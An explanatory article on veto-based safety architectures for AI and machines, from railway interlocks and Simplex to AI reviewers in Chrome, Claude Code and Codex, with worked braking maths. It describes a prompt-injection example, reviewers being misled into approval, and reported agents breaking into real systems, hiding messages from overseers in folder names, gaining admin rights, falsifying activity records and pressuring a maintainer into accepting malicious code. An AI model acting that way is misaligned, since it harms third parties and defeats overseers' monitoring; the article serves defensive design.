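# Veto-based and multi-component safety architectures for AI systems

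## What a veto architecture is and where it came from

A veto-based safety architecture divides an AI system into components and gives at least one of them the power to stop another's action before it takes effect. Engineers built railway interlocks and reactor shutdown systems on this principle long before anyone applied it to AI. It appeals to designers of AI systems because a sound veto lets them use a component whose behaviour nobody can verify.

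*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a veto architecture for the agent in Google's browser, a language model that carries out tasks for a user by clicking and typing on web pages. Suppose the user asks it to buy a T-shirt, and a customer review on the shop's site contains a hidden instruction to buy a gift card as well. This is prompt injection, in which instructions in material an AI reads are meant to redirect it from its user's task. If the attack works, the agent's planning model proposes buying the gift card. Before the browser acts, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic compares the proposal with the user's stated goal. A gift card does not serve that goal, so the critic should reject the purchase. The planner then gets feedback and makes a new plan, and after repeated rejections it can hand the task back to the user.

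In this example, the planner is the doer, the component that plans and proposes actions. The doer is usually the most capable part of a system and the hardest to verify. The critic is the checker, also called a guard, monitor or reviewer, which allows or vetoes what the doer proposes. The fallback is whatever takes over after a veto, here a new plan or, if that fails, the user. A safe state is a condition the system can stay in without causing harm, which for the shopping agent is an idle browser with nothing bought.

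Some systems can't reach a safe state just by stopping. A train can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its fallback has to keep flying it. Software can have the same problem. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable.

### What separates a veto from its neighbours

A veto takes effect whether or not the doer agrees with it, unlike advice such as a reviewer's comment on a piece of code, which the programmer may ignore.

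A warning is also weaker than a veto because the agent can disregard it. Claude Code, a coding agent that writes programs and runs commands on a user's machine, has both, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One component scans the files and web pages the agent reads. When it finds a suspected prompt injection, it adds a warning to the text, and the agent carries on. A separate classifier checks the agent's commands before they run and can block them. If the agent disregards the warning, only the classifier can stop a bad command.

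Voting is a different arrangement again, because a lone dissenter loses a vote. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, explained why this suits new software badly. Many industrial systems ran copies of a program on several computers and used the majority's output. An engineer who upgrades a minority of the computers changes nothing, however good the upgrade, because the old copies outvote the new ones. An engineer who upgrades the majority brings the system down if the upgrade has a bug. Sha and his co-authors called this the upgrade paradox. A veto avoids it by giving the components unequal roles: the new one acts, and the trusted one only has to stop it when necessary. (Several checkers may still vote among themselves on whether to intervene, and in the 1995 design they did.)

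People most often confuse a veto with training the doer to behave well. Training affects how often the doer proposes something dangerous, while a veto determines what happens to the proposal, so evidence that one works is not evidence about the other. Google used both, training its planner on known attacks and adding the critic. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) noted that when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in "Full Access" mode, the environment enforces no rules, although the model's training still teaches it to obey policy.

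### How a checker fails

A checker's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Statisticians call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. They have different denominators, so a checker can do very well on one and poorly on the other. In Anthropic's first published tests, the Claude Code classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 commands and other requests from employees' ordinary work, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what an employee wanted.

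Nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later, larger test in which the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11%. Anthropic had worked on the classifier between the two tests, but the commands were also different, and the published figures do not separate the two effects. A miss rate depends on both the checker and the set of dangerous actions used to test it, so anyone who quotes one should name the set.

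Engineers of protection systems use a broader measure, the probability of failure on demand: the chance that a protective component fails on an occasion when it is needed. For a checker, every dangerous proposal is a demand. Misjudging the proposal is one way to fail, but the checker may also have crashed, or answer too late, or the action may take a route that bypasses it. The amount of harm then follows from a multiplication:

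harmful actions per year = dangerous proposals per year × probability of failure on demand

If the doer makes 200 dangerous proposals a year and each has a 1% chance of getting past the guard, about two get through. Halving either number halves the harm, so it can help to both train the doer and guard it.

Ordinary safety engineering works with much lower failure rates than those published for AI reviewers. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the safety of critical software, roughly associate weak assurance with failure rates around one in a thousand, modest assurance with one in a million, and strong assurance with one in a billion. They call such allocations speculative, but a checker that misses one dangerous action in ten fails about a hundred times as often as even the weakest level allows.

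Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component faults from system failures. A component fault is a defect in one component, such as a checker whose process has died. In a system failure, each component meets its requirements, but the components interact in a way nobody anticipated. In their example, a self-driving car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the separate emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. Both systems work as specified, but the car makes an emergency stop for a box. Testing either system alone would not reveal this problem. In larger accidents, a small component fault often sets off the interaction.

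### From interlocks to AI reviewers

Railways needed procedures to keep two trains from being on the same stretch of track at once, and engineers later built such procedures into machinery. An interlock makes a dangerous combination of settings physically impossible, for instance by locking a signal lever while the points ahead are set the wrong way. It is a pure veto because it only blocks the move. Automatic shutdown systems, best known from nuclear plants, added a fallback by bringing the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes its limit.

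Both kinds of device guarded against people and equipment. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied the idea to software that nobody could fully verify. They were responding to industry's reluctance to change control software. In one of their anecdotes, a research department improved a production process, but the factory never adopted the improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Their Simplex architecture lets a new, complex controller run a machine while a simple, trusted one is ready to take over. They demonstrated it with a computer that balanced an upright pendulum, and invited the audience to put any bugs they liked into the control program. Sha and colleagues reported that the bugs could not make the balancing worse.

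*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass whether the output is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program overruns its time, the slow program sorts the items. The result is therefore correct no matter how faulty the fast program is.

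The method depends on checking an output being much easier than producing it. Commands to a machine can rarely be tested so clearly, since nobody can say whether a given rudder movement is "correct". Sha's less demanding rule for machines is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others without proof that they are correct. Engineers have since used neural networks as the untrusted controller. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) did this with a pendulum and a small rover.

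Google, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced reviewers for software agents within a few months of one another. Google announced Chrome's critic in December 2025. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier decides whether to approve actions in place of the user (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Until then, both coding tools had relied mainly on asking the user for approval, and the constant requests made long tasks impractical. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

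These products adopt only part of Sha's design. They keep the separation of roles, and Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for doing so. OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. But the reviewer is itself a language model, and nobody has verified it the way one can verify a slow sorting program. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and the company tells users not to treat it as a security guarantee.

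### Guarding a component or making it trustworthy

How useful such a reviewer is depends on an older disagreement about where safety should come from. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a dependability perspective from a trustworthiness perspective. A designer who takes the dependability perspective places little or no trust in the AI component and surrounds it with simpler ones, at least some of which conventional engineering can assure. Assuring a component means giving a justified argument that its failures stay below a stated rate. The trustworthiness perspective relies on the AI component itself, after careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and testing.

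Engineers guard AI systems because testing alone cannot show that failures are rare enough. If engineers know only that a system has run for a certain time without failure, the odds that it will run as long again without failure are about even. Catastrophic failures of an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aircraft makers don't have to rely on testing alone, because they understand how their software works and can argue from its design that it contains few faults or none. Nobody understands a neural network well enough to make that argument, because its behaviour comes from training on examples. The safety case for a system that contains one must therefore rest on parts that people do understand.

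Work on trustworthiness is also needed because a guard often needs AI to do its job. A drone that has to stay inside a block of airspace is easy to guard, because an ordinary navigation system can detect when it is about to leave. A self-driving car's guard has to locate pedestrians. Without machine learning, it can do little more than brake hard for whatever is in the way, and it will miss many hazards. With machine learning, it detects more and reacts earlier, but it also has the weakness it was meant to cover. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum. They recommend backing up guards that use some AI with layers of simpler guards, ending with at least one assured by conventional engineering. The middle layers reduce how often the crude last guard has to intervene.

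The argument also applies to software agents, but the main difficulty is judging intent rather than perception. A command is text, so the checker can read it exactly, but the command does not show whether the user wanted it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A simple, verifiable checker therefore cannot fully guard a coding agent, just as it cannot fully guard a car. A sandbox, which is an enforced limit on the files, networks and commands that an agent can reach, requires no judgement about intent, so it comes closer to the plain guard that Bloomfield and Rushby want at the bottom.

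Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also criticized doing without guards altogether. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they found that the corporate and national safety frameworks they examined relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model, which they likened to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The reviewers released since then meet part of this objection, because a separate component can now block the model's actions. In Chrome, though, the planner and its critic are both Gemini models, so the critic may be no more trustworthy than the planner.

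### The order of design tasks

The design of a veto architecture should start with the safety requirements rather than the checker, because even a perfect checker cannot help if it enforces the wrong rule. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that left out a hazard. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with what a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could do.

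Their account of traditional practice runs from the environment and the hazards, through requirements and design, to a written argument for safety. For a system with a veto, this suggests the following order:

1. Describe where the system will work and what it is for, list the ways it could lead to harm, and set a tolerable rate for each.
2. Divide the system. Decide which component proposes, which one holds the veto, what the fallback is and which safe state it leads to.
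3. Build the veto at a point that every dangerous action must pass. The means differ between a machine, where physics sets the limits, and a software agent, where permissions and intent do.
4. Choose how many misses and false blocks to accept, and how several vetoes combine.
5. Look for common causes that could make doer and checker fail together.
6. Examine the places where components meet, assuming that each one works as specified.
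7. Decide which actions need a person's approval and who may override a veto.
8. Test the assembled system, fallback included, and write down the argument that its failures stay below the rates from step 1.

Designers seldom finish the list in one pass, because protective components introduce new hazards. A fire-suppression system reduces the danger from fire, but the designer must then consider what happens when it fails.

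## Dividing the system and deciding which part holds the veto

Designers need to know which actions to stop before they can sensibly assign vetoes. Safety engineers identify these actions through hazard analysis. Nancy Leveson developed one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It suits systems with several interacting parts because it looks for system failures as well as component faults.

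### From hazards to vetoes

STPA treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers. Each controller sends commands, or "control actions", to the process below it and gets feedback in return. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses, such as customers losing their data. The analyst then identifies hazards, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines as system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard for data loss is that only a single copy exists. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint that a second, restorable copy must exist at all times.

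The analyst then asks how each control action could break a constraint. A controller can fail to give a needed command, give a harmful one, give a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let a command run for too long or too short a time.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts these steps to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Every tool works correctly, but the agent still leaks private medical information. To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues list the people the agent affects, what each of them values, and which behaviour would damage it. They turn "users value privacy" into a rule that a program can enforce: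 no email may contain event details that are private from its recipient. They want a component outside the agent to check every tool call against such rules before the call runs.

The table below does the same for an imaginary agent that changes a company's cloud servers. All its commands pass through a gateway, a small program that holds the credentials for the cloud account.

| Unsafe action | What detects it | What stops it | Safe state |
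|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a customer database that has no backup | A script that asks the cloud provider for a recent, tested backup | The gateway, which refuses the deletion | The database stays online |
| Opens private files to the internet | A rule that compares the new settings with a list of public folders | The gateway | The old settings stay in force |
| Removes servers at peak demand | A load monitor that the agent cannot edit | The gateway, which holds the command until demand falls | The current servers keep running |
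| Stops halfway through moving a database | A program that compares the two copies | The traffic switch, which ignores the new copy until both match | The old copy keeps serving customers |
| Fails to undo a faulty update | A health check from outside the network | Nothing to veto; an automatic rollback acts instead | The last working version runs |
| Shuts down a server that another team needs | Traffic records, plus a language model that reads the request | The gateway, until the other team answers | The server keeps running |

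Stopping the action is easy in most rows, and the gateway does much of it. Detection varies far more in difficulty, from looking up a backup, which a short script can do, to determining whether another team still needs a server, which no script can settle.

A veto cannot correct the faulty update, because the problem is a missing action and a veto can only block actions. Doshi and colleagues address this with a "mustlist" of steps that have to follow certain actions. They also use a blocklist of forbidden steps, an allowlist of steps that need no approval, and a set of steps that the user must confirm.

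The analysis should also cover the checker, because a veto is a control action and can do harm. If the gateway blocks the command that would undo a faulty update, customers stay offline. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses language models to help with hazard analysis. It finds hazards in the surrounding safeguards, such as a report being emailed with unresolved validation errors.

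An analyst can fill in such a table only for an agent with a defined job. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the hazards of a specific function follow from what it does and its surroundings, whereas a general-purpose model might be given any task in any setting. They suggest asking how an incompetent or malicious person could do harm in the same position. As an example of a hazard that should have been anticipated, they cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users trained within a day to post racist messages.

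Where a row has no workable detector, changing the system's job may be easier than inventing a detector. A driverless shuttle bus in ordinary traffic needs a checker that can recognise cars and pedestrians, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that a shuttle on its own track does not need sophisticated AI perception. Similarly, the cloud agent could be given an account that contains only test servers.

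### What the checker perceives

Once designers know what each checker has to detect, they must decide where it gets its information. Bloomfield and Rushby divide an AI system into perception and action. Perception builds a local model of the system's current surroundings. Action combines this with a domain model, which describes how things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake. A checker needs both models. Engineers can usually write its domain model by hand and verify it, but the local model is much harder to get right without machine learning.

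Their report sets out eight architectures. In the table, an action checker is conventional software that reviews the AI's proposed actions. A backup guard is a simple emergency system that reads the sensors independently and uses no machine learning.

| Architecture | What the checker perceives | Can engineers assure the whole? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI perception and AI action, with no checker | Nothing | No. Safety rests on AI components whose behaviour nobody can guarantee. |
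| 2. The AI with a backup guard | A crude picture of its own | Yes, because the guard does not depend on AI. It must still cover every hazard without intervening intolerably often. |
| 3. The AI with an action checker | The doer's local model | No. Engineers can verify the checker's logic but not the picture it uses. |
| 4. The AI with an action checker and a backup guard | The action checker uses the doer's model; the guard has its own crude picture | Yes, through the guard. The action checker reduces how often the guard must step in. |
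| 5. The AI with an action checker that has separate AI perception | A second local model, from a different AI | No. Nobody has assured the second model either, and nothing compares the two. |
| 6. Two different AI perception systems build one model for both doer and action checker | The combined model | Weakly. Different systems should miss fewer objects between them, but nobody can show how many fewer. |
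| 7. The combined model and action checker, plus a backup guard | The action checker uses the combined model; the guard has its own crude picture | Yes, through the guard, which should have to act less often than with a single perception system. |
| 8. The combined model and action checker, plus several backup guards for different conditions | As in the row above, with a detector that picks the guard to suit the conditions | Yes, if engineers can also assure the detector. |

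Every architecture marked "yes" contains a guard that perceives the world without AI. A checker that relies on the doer's perception cannot stop a danger that perception misses. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the planner proposes to drive on, and the checker approves because it uses the same faulty data. Better checking logic would not help. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published safety layers for self-driving cars, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance.

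A perception system can detect an object and still fail to predict its path. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so the tracker never established where she was heading. An action checker that relied on that tracker's predictions would have had no predicted collision to act on.

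The "no" for a checker with its own AI perception looks harsh, because Bloomfield and Rushby expect separate perception to improve safety, although disagreements between the two models can cause false alarms. They object that nobody can assure either model, and that both may miss the same hard cases. They give somewhat more credit to a single combined model, but combining has its own risks, as the Uber car showed. Choosing between "no" and "weakly" is a matter of engineering judgement, and a designer could reasonably prefer two separate models.

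Specialised backup guards are an attempt to make the last layer less crude by matching the guard to the driving conditions. Without using AI, a guard for dense traffic might rely on forward radar and emergency braking, while one for motorways might use cameras to monitor the road further ahead and reduce speed. The weak point is the detector that chooses between them. If it relies on machine learning, it will make errors of its own, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns about any component that has to recognise whether a system is within its permitted operating conditions.

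A software agent's local model consists of the instructions, files and tool outputs it has read. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe three incidents involving Anthropic's models in cybersecurity tests. The agents' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online, and the agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. A checker that had read only those instructions would have started from the same false information. A firewall, or a program that looked up who owned each target, would not have depended on it.

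The cloud agent could make the same kind of mistake by treating a customer database as a test copy. Its checker should therefore query the cloud provider to find out what the database is and who uses it. The agent's explanation can help a checker understand the purpose of a command, but it is poor evidence about the resource the command will change.

### Three requirements for enforcement

A checker with good information can still fail if the agent can bypass or corrupt it. In a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three requirements for a component that enforces access rules: it must see every action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. A language model that serves as a checker can see every action, but it is hard to protect from tampering and too large to verify.

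Designers can ensure that the model sees every tool call by routing all of them through it, but it is harder to know what counts as an action. Lu and Bengio report that in tests OpenAI ran in 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another on a shared service for installing software packages. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the messages, the agents began writing new ones in folder names. A checker that reviewed each command for signs of an attack might well have allowed the creation of a folder.

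Tampering affects conventional software as well. The same agents exploited a flaw in the package service, which was supposed to limit their internet access, and gained administrator rights over it. A language model can also be corrupted through what it reads, even if nobody changes its code. About 7% of the OpenAI agents that investigators examined had experimented, on a small scale, with making an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. In a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities and sent misleading messages to pressure a human maintainer into accepting malicious code. A model that reads the doer's arguments is vulnerable to the same kind of pressure.

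Careful placement does not get around the size requirement. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a popular software-testing library, says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools to handle usefully.

Designers can get around this by separating enforcement from judgement. In the cloud example, the gateway can be a reference monitor. It holds the only credentials, enforces the fixed rules, and refuses any command without a valid approval. The language model sits behind it and answers questions that need judgement. The model can still approve the wrong command, but it cannot override a fixed rule, and a crash does not let unapproved commands through.

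### Four candidates for the checker

Researchers disagree about how much of the judgement a checker can safely take on and what it should be made of. The simplest option is conventional code. A correct rule blocks the forbidden action every time, whereas an attacker may need to get past a fallible reviewer only once. Doshi and colleagues modelled their calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the agent had no rules, but found none after rules were added. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people under those rules.

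Rules of this kind depend on labels, though. A program can stop private data from reaching an outside address only if something has marked the data as private. Doshi and colleagues propose that tools supply these labels through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For tools from an open market, someone would first have to verify that the labels are trustworthy. If a language model assigns the labels, the rule inherits the model's mistakes. The Alloy result also concerns a formal model of an agent, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the component that would intercept real tool calls.

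A more ambitious candidate for holding the veto is a verifier that requires proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In one version, the AI must supply a proof with each proposed action, and a gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works internally.

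The main objection is that a proof about a model of the world is only as good as the model. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach just moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. It can also allow for its own errors. If the chance that the model is wrong at any step is at most ε, a guarantee that covers n steps holds in reality with at least this probability:

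(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of completing every step without an error is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Guarantees of this kind are therefore much more useful for short, contained tasks.

Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a world model does not have to be exact. A proof can use a looser claim, such as that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, as long as the claim is true. This works well for temperatures, but critics replied by asking what the corresponding bound on human psychology would be for an AI that might manipulate people, and the proposal has no convincing answer yet. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is also sceptical that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

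Bloomfield and Rushby call Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative" and discuss it as a way of avoiding faults in the AI itself, which they consider infeasible for learned components. That criticism does not fully fit the gatekeeper version, which treats the AI as untrusted and so resembles the guards they favour. Their other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps in their account of how engineers develop critical systems. It does not explicitly cover hazard analysis, the validation of safety requirements or the overall safety argument, which they consider the hardest steps and the most prone to failure. For example, a gatekeeper for the cloud agent could prove that every deletion follows the rules and still permit a disaster because nobody had identified the hazard.

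The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a gatekeeper, which it described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, but it has changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled its search for a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as energy grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also judged early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

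These reasons do not rule out a working gatekeeper, but the programme ends in 2027 and will probably not have tested one on a powerful general-purpose AI by then. It is now building tools that let AI agents write and check proofs on a large scale. Making proofs easier to produce will help, but Ammann acknowledges that trust will then depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to inspect. The objection about the world model therefore remains even if AI can write proofs with almost no effort.

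Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed a third kind of checker, a predictor with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this "Scientist AI", and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worked out a formal argument for its safety. The predictor estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause a specified harm, and ordinary code compares the estimate with a threshold. If p is the probability of harm, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The code blocks the action when

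log-odds of harm if the system acts − log-odds of harm if it abstains > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% gives a difference of about 0.70. Raising it from one in a million to two in a million gives 0.69, so a single threshold treats the two almost alike. Designers would need to set α separately for harms of different kinds.

Bengio's argument for such a checker is that training gives it no reason to deceive. Developers train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what its predictions bring about. They also record most texts as claims that somebody made, so that the predictor learns to explain why people say things instead of imitating them. To help a dangerous plan succeed, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training favours that pattern. Bengio and colleagues express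 the argument as a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue on general grounds that both quantities are small, so confidence in the guarantee depends on how convincing one finds those grounds.

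Even if the bound holds, it covers only one kind of failure, and excludes prompt injection and honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power. Honest mistakes, like those Claude Code's classifier made about what users had agreed to, may well be the bigger problem for a checker in daily use. The proposal also lacks a finished method for sorting texts into facts and claims. Hatfield-Dodds worries that anyone can turn a tool without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. This matters less for a checker, since Bengio's design already puts the agency in a separate component and uses the predictor to restrain it.

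The last candidate, another language model, is a practical choice because coding and browser agents already use one. It can read a whole conversation and judge whether a command fits the user's wishes, even in situations no rule covers. However, it only lowers the chance of harm. Suppose a reviewer misses 11% of dangerous commands, the rate in Anthropic's larger test, and an attacker makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. A real attacker could do better by learning from each refusal. A reviewer that resembles the doer may also share its mistakes.

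Few researchers expect one kind of checker to do everything. Lu and Bengio want Scientist AI to work alongside conventional controls and independent verifiers. For example, before an agent installs a software patch, Scientist AI's predictor would estimate whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt a service or create a new weakness. Other components would check whether the agent has permission and the right target.

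For the cloud agent, conventional code should hold the veto over deletions without a backup and over public access to private files, because both rules are easy to state and a mistake can do serious harm. Formal proof is most useful for the gateway itself, which is small and has a clear specification. ARIA's new direction could help with that proof, since Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a first demonstration. Only a person or a fallible model can judge whether another team may need a server. The designer can make a wrong approval less harmful by letting the agent switch servers off but not delete them, so that the other team can turn its server back on.

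## Building a veto for vehicles, robots and other machines

When a gateway refuses to delete a database, nothing changes, but a car keeps moving when its latest command is blocked. A moving machine's checker therefore has to intervene while the fallback can still work. This kind of protection, called runtime assurance, keeps an unverified controller safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding it when necessary. The checker can switch to a backup controller, correct the doer's command, or restrict the doer to actions that engineers have worked out in advance.

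### Switching at the last safe moment

The Simplex architecture switches between the doer and a backup controller. Its checker allows the doer's action only if, in every state the action could lead to, the backup controller could still keep the system safe. The checker can therefore allow a bad driving decision if braking afterwards would still keep the car safe.

The checker repeats the same steps many times a second:

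1. Read the doer's proposed action and the machine's current state, such as its position and speed.
2. Predict every state the machine could reach before the next check, allowing for errors in the sensors and the model.
3. Test whether the backup controller could recover from each of those states.
4. If it could, let the action through. If not, give control to the backup.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller simply brakes, slowing the car by 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. If v is the speed, t the delay and b the braking, the car needs this distance to stop:

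v × t + v² / (2b) = 15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 m

The checker runs only every 0.1 seconds, so it must act before the gap shrinks to 21.75 m. If the doer requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the checker allows it, the car covers 1.51 m before the next check and reaches 15.2 m/s, from which it needs another 22.29 m to stop. The checker must veto this request once the gap is below 1.51 + 22.29 = 23.80 m. It can allow a request to hold a steady speed until the gap is 23.25 m.

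| Delay | Braking | Time between checks | Distance to stop from 15 m/s | Veto the acceleration below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 0.1 s | 21.75 m | 23.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 0.1 s | 26.25 m | 28.4 m |
| 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | 0.1 s | 31.1 m | 33.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 0.1 s | 35.6 m | 38.0 m |
| 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 21.75 m | 32.3 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 1.5 m to the limit, and reducing braking from 6 to 4 m/s² adds almost 10 m. Checking less often also increases the limit substantially because the car travels further before the checker can react, although the stopping distance stays the same.

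These figures assume that the car stops accelerating as soon as the backup takes over. If the car kept accelerating during the 0.2-second delay, the limit would be 24.9 m. The designer also has to assume the weakest braking the car might have, since the checker may not have information about how slippery the road is. The checker will therefore sometimes intervene unnecessarily on a dry road.

### Estimating what the backup can recover from

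One formula gives all the recoverable states for the car, but they are harder to find for most machines. A controller can't rescue a falling pendulum by braking, so the designer has to estimate the positions and speeds from which the backup controller could rebalance it. Control engineers call this set of states the backup's region of attraction.

Nesti and colleagues estimated it for a pendulum with a motor that turns a horizontal arm and a pole that swings freely at the arm's end. A small neural network keeps the pole upright by moving the arm, and a simple linear controller serves as the backup. The state x consists of four numbers, the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which they change. Nobody knows the exact shape of the region of attraction, so the researchers fitted the largest ellipsoid they could inside it:

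xᵀPx < 1

P is a table of 16 numbers that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side is an instability index, which is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The network stays in control while the index is below 1. When the researchers pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability and the checker switched to the backup. The network took over again once the pole was steady.

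The checker also switches if the network's command arrives late. This is a realistic concern because the slowest of 10,000 measured commands took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

In Nesti and colleagues' other use case, a small wheeled rover drove itself along a 20-metre corridor with obstacles. They defined three zones around the rover, using distances from a lidar (a laser range sensor), instead of calculating a region of attraction. The checker limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person has to confirm before the network can drive again. The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor.

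They then tried to make the rover crash. They drove it towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s, and the checker slowed and stopped it in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the checker ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. Finally, they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The checker slowed the rover where the walls were close, and the rover completed the course.

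In normal driving the network could not request more than 1 m/s, so the two speed limits had no effect until the researchers interfered. The zones at the rover's sides were too small for full speed, because larger ones would have caused constant false stops in a corridor two metres wide. Nesti and colleagues considered the smaller zones sufficient because the network normally drives slowly. Part of the protection therefore depends on the doer, which a Simplex design is supposed to avoid.

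The separation between doer and checker was stricter. Both ran on the same chip, but in isolated virtual machines. Only the checker's machine could operate the motors, and on the rover that machine also had no internet connection.

The Simplex rule tests the predicted next state, but the pendulum's checker tested the current one to save computing time. Nesti and colleagues argued that their ellipsoid was well inside the true region, and they never saw a failure. They did not recommend the shortcut for other designs. Even a checker that does predict may not look far enough ahead.

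*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) describes tests of a checker on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The checker predicted the robot's state one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. In 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers reversed the doer's steering for three seconds, and the robot never exceeded the limit. With the same design, the real robot strayed 5 to 11 m from its path.

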